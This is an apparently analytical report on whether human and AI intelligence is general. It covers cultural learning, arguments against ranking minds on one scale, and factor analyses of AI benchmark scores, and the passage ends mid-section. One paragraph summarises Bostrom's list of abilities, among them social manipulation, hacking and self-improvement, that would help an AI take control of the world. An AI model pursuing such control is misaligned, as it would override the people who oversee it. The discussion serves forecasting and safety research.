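Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thinks individual intelligence gets too much credit for human success. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Henrich (2016) asks how people came to live in such different habitats with so few genetic adaptations to each. If intelligence were the answer, clever people should manage well in an unfamiliar place. He tests this prediction against the fate of lost European explorers.

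John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the North-West Passage with several years' food, a good library and equipment for making fresh water. Ice trapped the ships, and Franklin and all his men died in a region where other people had lived for thousands of years, as John Kay describes in his 2018 review of *The Secret of Our Success*. Robert Burke and William Wills were the first Europeans to cross Australia, but got stuck at Cooper's Creek on the way back. They couldn't fish or hunt well enough to survive, so they relied on fish from local people and on nardoo, a plant that is harmful unless prepared correctly. Both died, but their companion John King survived because local people took him in.

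These men's deaths show that a human brain and a strong motive are not enough to survive. But the men were weakened, in small groups, and had little time to experiment, so we can't tell from their deaths how much people could work out in better conditions.

A population that keeps trying and copying things for generations can develop methods that would be very hard for any individual to discover. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* recounts Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, which people make safe by prolonged soaking and toasting. Cyanide can cause harm over many years in amounts too small to taste, so a cook who skipped steps would see no ill effects at first and might slowly poison the family.

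Henrich calls such a population a *collective brain*, whose power depends on its size and how well connected its members are. In the book, he attributes our technology and success to collective brains rather than to "the innate inventive power or creative abilities of individual brains" (quoted in Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains*, 2016). He also argues that a group can lose skills if it shrinks or becomes isolated.

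But culture can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home has access to much of the same culture as the children there, but doesn't learn to read. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* found that populations of agents with too little ability of their own could not sustain reliable learning from each other, because their neighbours' behaviour was not worth copying. Klotz describes general intelligence as a capacity for acquiring other capacities, and credits it with the spread of people from the African savannah to tundra and remote islands. People may use that capacity mostly to learn from their culture.

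According to *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, one prominent view is that people have evolved abilities specifically for acquiring and passing on culture. If that is right, the breadth of human ability comes largely from a specialised skill, learning from other people, that is useful in almost every domain. Herrmann's comparison of children and apes, in which the children were far ahead only on the social tasks, fits this view well.

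So a society is much more general than any of its members. Chollet makes the same point in a footnote and adds that pooling many people over time, or giving them tools, widens what they can do without making them universal.

### An archipelago of experts

What individuals learn from their culture may be a set of narrow skills. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that most human expertise consists of such skills. He is replying to a 2025 paper in which David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell describe true intelligence as doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that explains gravity, electric forces and the fading of sound. By contrast, they don't consider a vast collection of calculators intelligent, however much it can do.

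Kilov thinks hardly anyone would pass this test. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. They had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads at once. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone solved the problem.

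Experts can be just as narrow. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at *Where's Waldo?* puzzles. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a simulator of keyhole surgery, though the simulator may be a poor measure of surgical skill.

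Even scientific breakthroughs may depend less on unifying insight than they seem to. Kilov cites evidence that each of a creative person's works has roughly the same chance of being a hit, so people who produce more works have more hits. He writes that if 10,000 people toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen or more heads by luck. The true figure is about 207, which strengthens his point.

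Kilov concludes that a machine made of millions of separate modules, such as one for diagnosing eye disease and another for reading contracts, would be generally intelligent. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts". If brittle skills count as intelligence in people, it would be inconsistent not to count them in a machine.

Kilov's evidence fits the research on transfer, and both are compatible with a general ability to learn. People who trained as radiologists could have trained as accountants instead. An archipelago with no way of adding islands could not handle a new kind of task, so it would have breadth without much intelligence by Chollet's definition. The tumour experiment also counts somewhat against Kilov, since people could use the analogy once someone pointed it out. He accepts that genuine transfer happens, and says only that it is less common than it looks.

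### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general", and LeCun himself calls it "a question of vocabulary". Both accept that people can learn many different things, that nobody can learn everything, that finite minds have to specialise, and that computers play chess better than people do. LeCun also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which is close to what Hassabis means by AGI.

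For everyday purposes Hassabis's usage seems better because it distinguishes humans from pocket calculators. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous summarises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues treat humans as the clearest examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something that lacks it.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because researchers who think humans are general may aim only to copy humans. That is a fair worry about strategy, but it doesn't show that humans are not general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more practical objection that "human-level" is not a fixed standard, since people differ in education, culture and tools.

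Other disagreements are about how brains work and would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Hassabis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain probably has some common principles underlying all its abilities, along with specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities. The evidence so far from brain damage and test scores fits a mixture of the two views.

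They also disagree about whether a general method has to perform worse than a specialised one, which is easier to test in machines. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a variant of the program that mastered Go later broke previous records in chess, so a more general learning method beat one designed for a single game. But each trained copy played only the game it had practised.

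## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about how broad human intelligence is. A related dispute is whether a mind with many abilities has an overall level of intelligence at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual view the *linear model*. On this view, all intelligent beings fall at least roughly on a single line from less to more intelligent, with mice below chimpanzees, chimpanzees below people, and perhaps some future machine above everyone.

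People rely on the linear model when they say that machine intelligence is growing exponentially, because a graph of intelligence over time needs a single scale for its vertical axis. The model also implies that any machine that goes from below people to above them must pass through the human level on the way.

### Where definitions of superintelligence need a line

The mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time, so it doesn't require the linear model. A machine that met it would dominate every human being. Good added that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. That step depends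 only on skill at designing machines, so it doesn't require dominance.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition also compares minds domain by domain, but "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and someone has to decide which domains are of interest.

Bostrom does use a line to describe how machines might advance. He wrote that the best AI of the time was far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", and that a later machine might reach rough parity. A machine can be far below humans without a single scale, as long as all the reasonable metrics agree. Parity does require a single scale, because a machine that is ahead of people in some domains and behind in others can be level with them on one metric and well above or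 below them on another. The date when it draws level therefore depends on the metric.

### The case against the linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human standard keeps shifting. Mastery of chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then people decided it was not enough. But people may have had a good reason to change their minds. It was sensible to think that only a broadly capable mind could play chess that well until chess programs proved otherwise.

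Another objection is that the standard favours humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, so machines could just as well be measured against apes. People can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. How much this matters depends on why the comparison is being made. A hospital that wants to know whether a program can do its radiologists' work has to compare it with radiologists.

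Their more serious objection is that nobody can turn many abilities into one number without making arbitrary choices. Someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, score the agent on each and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for hopeless failure at something important. If one such procedure put a machine's intelligence at 3.56, another that was about as plausible would always give a very different result. A real, unified capacity behind all the tasks might be a reason to favour one procedure over the other, but they doubt that such a capacity exists. Human vision, for example, takes very complex processing, and it isn't clear that it belongs to the same capacity as solving word puzzles.

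Legg and Hutter make the same kind of choice when they give each environment a weight in their formula for intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that this assumes we can compare and add up success in different environments. It also argues that if different forms of intelligence can't be compared, it is meaningless to call one the best. That goes slightly too far, because an agent that outperformed all the others in every environment would still be the best.

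The writer Kevin Kelly argued earlier against the linear model in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium. He compared the model to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, although every living species has been evolving for equally long. He wrote that nobody has evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse from least to most intelligent. Squirrels can remember where they hid thousands of acorns, and calculators excel at arithmetic, but both are much less capable in other ways. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

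Kelly also predicted that no single machine would beat people at everything they do. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift a person, but no one machine can beat an average person at everything. This prediction doesn't follow from his claim about scales. Even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions, one machine could be ahead of people on all of them. Kelly's better reason was that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once. But such trade-offs prevent a machine from beating people at everything only if its resources are similar to theirs.

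### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to stop sorting AI systems into narrow, general and superintelligent. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, by acting as people do, or inwardly, by using the same mental processes. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either, because it shares no evolutionary history or bodily needs with us. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where they excel.

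Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet the classifier mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. Some critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs don't understand what they are labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, a single result reveals little about a system's other abilities, whether it is a bizarre mistake or an impressive success such as a high score on an IQ test.

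Minds that work very differently may still be comparable, just as one chess player can beat another who thinks in a different way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that several approaches to machine intelligence allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with people in abilities such as planning or science.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant systems* for AI systems that combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. Her examples were the chatbots of the time, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also made up facts and tended to agree with whatever their users already believed. She uses *hyperintelligent* for both savant systems and superintelligent ones, which would outsmart people in every way.

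Schneider argues that AI need not become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. She defines *strict AGI* as a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from those of a normal human. A chatbot that overcame all its weaknesses would still not qualify, because it could find ten quotations in milliseconds, and its designers would have no reason to slow it down to fit the definition. It could therefore become superintelligent without ever being a strict AGI, in which case people waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning would not get one.

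Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, although they note that many autistic people find the concept of a savant deeply problematic. They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. The difference in architecture is weak support for this prediction, because chess programs work very differently from grandmasters' brains, yet no grandmaster can now beat the best programs.

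Examples of what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter then gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right.

### When the weights matter

The three imaginary agents from the start of the report show how far the objection about arbitrary weights goes. Here they are again with a fourth, D, and their totals under two weightings:

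| Agent | Chess | Diagnosis | Navigation | Total, equal weights | Total, chess counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 24 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 33 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 30 |

The objection succeeds for A and B, because which of them has the higher total depends on the weights.

It fails for C, which dominates both. Model X and Model Y might give C very different scores, but both would put it first.

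D dominates neither A nor B, since A is better at chess and B is better at navigation. But B's total is higher than D's only if navigation counts more than four times as much as each of the other domains, and A's is higher only if chess counts more than five times as much. Anyone who thinks the three domains are roughly similar in importance can therefore rank D above both without choosing exact weights. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a good argument against a complete ranking of all minds, but it doesn't rule out a partial ranking.

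*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, defends comparisons like the one between D and B. If a brother composes better music and his sister writes better novels, it may be hard to say who is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, Soares and Yudkowsky think it starts to seem silly to insist that they are equally smart. If each sibling leads by the same margin in every skill where they are better, his total score is higher only if his one skill counts more than two thousand times as much as each of hers.

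But the number two thousand depends on how finely we divide the domains. A pocket calculator is better than its owner at two thousand different multiplications, but that doesn't make it smarter. The reply works only if the two thousand skills are really different and worth having. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably accept this, because they care mainly about skills of "immense practical importance". They see no need to work out exact intelligence levels for ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies.

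### The same objection applied to size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017), released on 1 April, parodies arguments against superhuman AI by applying them to size. It gives seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it might refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and there is no single accepted measure even for humans. On this argument, any future machine would be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that lamp posts appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but explains that it is about a more general notion of largeness.

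The conclusion is absurd because a container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person. Like agent C, it ranks higher whichever of these measures we choose. The parody is therefore a good reply to Kelly, who inferred that "smarter than humans" is meaningless from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that minds have no single natural scale, because sizes don't have one either. Whether a lamp post is larger than a hippopotamus depends on whether we mean height or weight.

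The parody also gives little reason to think that machines will surpass people in every domain. We know ships are larger than people from seeing them, not from an argument about measures. Size has only a few dimensions, and geometry connects them, so doubling length, width and height multiplies volume by eight. A ship that weighs a thousand tonnes can hardly be narrower than a person. No similar law prevents a machine from being far ahead of people in 999 domains and behind them in one.

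### How much smarter

Even when it is clear which of two agents is smarter, there may be no answer to how much smarter it is. Numbers on an *ordinal* scale show only order. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A *ratio* scale, such as kilograms, has a true zero as well, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10. Because 0°C is not a true zero, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

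Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, compares intelligence scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. One step up the scale can mean about twice the hardness, as from topaz to corundum, or about four times, as from corundum to diamond. IQ has no zero and measures only how far a person is from the average of a group, so someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70. Brock draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental attributes without first checking whether larger amounts of them are made up of smaller amounts, as larger lengths are.

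Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that measures of AI have the same problem. A higher score on a maths test is decent evidence of greater ability, but a person who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. The odds of winning a game do form a ratio scale, but the best chess programs never lose to people, so on that scale they would be infinitely better than any human. Lewis doubts that they are, because much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

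His most striking example uses the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in the history of computing. Measured in doublings, the update added only 1.3, compared with 8.2 for the climb from one minute to 293. The models rank in the same order either way, but which advance was greater depends on whether one counts minutes or doublings.

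Lewis thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, has the same problem because its intervals depend on the statistical model behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, also acknowledges that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones instead and comparing examples of different models' work side by side.

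The lack of units undermines weighted totals too. Suppose we stretch the chess scale in the table so that a 9 becomes a 12 and a 5 stays a 5. This doesn't change who is better at chess, but with equal weights A now beats B 21 to 19. C still comes first, because dominance depends only on the order within each domain.

### What it would take for AI to surpass people

Someone who says that AI will surpass humans may mean that one system will be better than every person at everything. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) calls an AI *supercompetent* if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. This claim doesn't require weighting the domains or measuring them in a common unit, but a single exception, however trivial, is enough to refute it.

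The claim that AI is smarter than people overall allows more exceptions, but it requires a lead that holds under any reasonable choice of weights, like D's lead over B. In the discussion of the forum post about graphs, one commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought a single line would describe that jump reasonably well. The line works at both ends, where nearly all weightings give the same ranking, but it is misleading in the middle, where a system may be as good as an expert at one task and useless at the next.

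The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects superintelligence as a product of imagination. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker accepts that the general factor, *g*, is useful for comparing people, but likens it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but this doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete.

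Aaronson replies that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said much the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations. He asks what will happen when machines can do everything important that people can do, but much better. Pinker's objection to extrapolating *g* doesn't answer this, because the question doesn't depend on *g* or any other scale. Pinker also points out that even driving turned out to be much harder for AI than he had expected. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of when machines will surpass people, but not to think the idea makes no sense.

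For most predictions about AI's effects to come true, AI usually needs to be superior only in the domains that produce those effects. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He thought that strength in only a few narrow areas might be enough, and that an AI strong in one of the six could use it to acquire others. Weakness in an unrelated area, such as poetry, would not make such an AI less dangerous. But Bostrom sets a high standard for strength, counting an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

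Even then, it is unclear how much power such an advantage would bring. Bostrom suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what people are to mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse. People can set traps for mice, but an elephant has no good way of getting rid of them, even though its brain is far larger than theirs.

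## Whether AI models have a general factor

A single score for AI models is most useful if their abilities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can check this with the statistics Spearman used on schoolchildren, with models in place of pupils and *benchmarks* in place of tests. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of marking. One might consist of postgraduate science questions, and another of faults in real software that the model has to repair.

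David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in 2024, using 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmark scores was 0.73, compared with about 0.30 between human mental tests, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. As Krakauer recounts, Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, or learned knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

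### Results from newer models

Most later studies have found an even stronger factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six kinds of creative task. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, which included four benchmarks that imitate professional work or tool use.

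| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods. Zhu also counted the same model at different settings as separate models, though merging these entries did not weaken the factor.

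*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in late 2025, reported a lower figure, with the first principal component capturing about half the variance. This may be because the benchmarks were unusually varied, covering video, computer games and the use of a desktop computer as well as questions and code. A second component was much weaker and on the borderline of statistical significance. Models ranked high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

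Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark would.

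There is less agreement about whether models also have narrower factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A 2026 study of 60 models found eight. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. A strict rule, *parallel analysis*, keeps a factor only if it is larger than those that usually appear in random data. In Zhu's data, only the largest factor passed. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, while the next factor's was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57.

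But a factor too small to pass can still be useful. Zhu hid each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so he did most of the analysis on small subsets. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and postgraduate science. The first component of these models' scores accounted for 90% of the variance.

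He then left out the science benchmark and divided the models by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that developers all trained ever larger models on ever more data until early 2024, and then began to specialise.

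The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. With so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component of roughly 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to test. The 92% figure is much stronger evidence because when he randomly shuffled the scores of those eight models, the first component exceeded 61% only one time in twenty.

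The fall from 92% to 80% could have causes other than specialisation. Correlations shrink in any group whose members are unusually similar, as they did among Spearman's able students. The group from 2023 and early 2024 ranged from Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models, to GPT-4 and Claude 3. If the models of mid-2024 were closer in ability, their correlations would have fallen even without specialisation. Some benchmarks were also becoming too easy. Once most models score above 90%, the differences between them are small and depend more on luck.

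Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation, that most of the correlations turned negative after he removed the general factor, is largely a product of his method. He removed the first component, on which the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must therefore have a negative remainder on at least one other. This forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

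After the general factor was removed, competition mathematics still correlated with postgraduate science at 0.59, while school arithmetic correlated with postgraduate science at −0.80. So some models may well be better at hard reasoning and others at routine calculation, but these differences fall within only the remaining 10% of the variance.

### Why scores might correlate anyway

The most obvious reason AI models' scores correlate is that newer models are better at nearly everything. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on any benchmark, so two benchmarks with nothing else in common will correlate if the models span enough years. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring each model's scores against the trend for its release date. The first component's share of the variance across his five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. When Zhu made a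 similar correction, the general factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 75% to 60%. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

Larger models also tend to be better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that controlling for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance. A factor model that took account of size gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%.

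Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, that analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for how they flatten out near the top and bottom of a test. Rescaling the scores without accounting for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the factor, with little contribution from size.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and point out that many were modified or combined versions of a few base models. Counting them all separately treats related models as if they were independent. They found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks described the results better than a general factor alone.

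Krakauer gives two further reasons. Models may share strengths because developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and work to improve their models' scores on all of them.

Finally, the benchmarks may be too alike. Haznitrama and colleagues take their single factor as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different range of tests. If benchmarks cover only what is easy to mark automatically, a general factor in their scores can't show that models' other abilities follow the same pattern.

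Even a real and very strong factor would not make any model generally capable. The bad pocket devices had correlated abilities but no breadth, and Krakauer's factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when models were much worse than they are now.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the *deep* world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the *contingent* world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers pay for all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

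AI models could show a general factor even if progress in one ability never helped another. Suppose one company spends £10 million on each of five abilities and another spends £2 million on each. The first company's model will be better at all five. The benchmarks would show a strong general factor caused by the difference in the companies' budgets.

There is some evidence for each. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, as one would expect in the deep world. On the other hand, developers now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one domain spread easily to the rest. Hardy and colleagues also found that some adjustments after a model's main training can raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

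Epoch AI took the pattern among Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had made no similar effort. Its models have since improved greatly at mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's toughest problems in early 2026, while the later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The improvement fits either world, because outsiders can't tell how much of it came from work on mathematics and how much from general progress.

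Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not been trained on, and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. If they do, that would favour the deep world. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make general capability look less important than it is.

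Haznitrama and colleagues ran an experiment that comes fairly close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated only 0.09 with that average. The combined result is evidence for the deep world, while the picture version's result suggests that visual reasoning is partly separate. With at most ten models, though, the true correlation for the picture version could easily be 0.5. Developers may also have trained some of the models on similar puzzles.

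A more direct test would resemble the experiments on transfer in people. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in law and compare it with an untouched copy on law, chemistry and programming. If the general factor is deep, the extra training would improve all three subjects, and if it is contingent, only law. Correlations between finished models' scores can't show which is true, for the same reason that a table of human test scores can't show what causes *g*.

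The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI expects that even in the contingent world, models could keep improving in all areas, but only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement separately.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats models as if they differed in only one ability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has been tested on all of them, and older and newer models have often been tested on different ones, so a simple average would be unfair. The index solves this problem with a method from educational testing, where exam boards have to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty.

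The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply scores rise with capability. These numbers predict a model's score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, but only 12% on one with a difficulty of 170. A model with a capability of 160 should score 88% and 27% on the same two benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

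Models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models and benchmarks. Suppose an old model has been tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, and their other scores then show how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one.

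The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included.

The index doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across domains. A model that scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in coding can have the same ECI as one with the reverse scores, if the benchmarks are equally difficult. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have 155 overall and 160 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with 160 overall would be expected to do.

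*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four scores instead of one. The scores cover solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the kinds of question found in older benchmarks. The paper dates from the end of August and includes Claude Fable 5, but not the models released that autumn. The four scores were much better than a single score at predicting results that the analysts had held back. However, the analysis also included groups of people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models, so part of the improvement may come from including them.

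The data also included only 6% of the possible scores, and at first the calculation gave different answers each time it ran. To get one set of abilities, the analysts had to assume, among other things, that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. So there are probably several dimensions, but it's uncertain whether they are these four.

### Systems with only one ability

All these studies examine language models, which developers design to do many things. Some other AI systems can do only one task. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the best human players at Go but could not answer a question about the game or repair software.

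A group of AI systems that each excel in only one domain would have no general factor. Suppose AlphaGo, a chess program and the protein program AlphaFold each score 100 in their own domain and 0 in the other two. Scores in any two domains then correlate at −0.5, because the system that excels in one always fails in the other. Adding a few hundred language models would change the correlations, depending on how good they were at Go, chess and proteins. Whether AI has a general factor therefore depends on which systems researchers include.

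The benchmarks usually determine which models are included. AlphaGo can't read a science question, so it would not have the four scores needed for a place on the ECI.

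## How AI systems compare with humans, domain by domain

To compare AI models with people rather than with each other, researchers need a *human baseline*, a human score on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on whose score they choose.

### Which human to compare with

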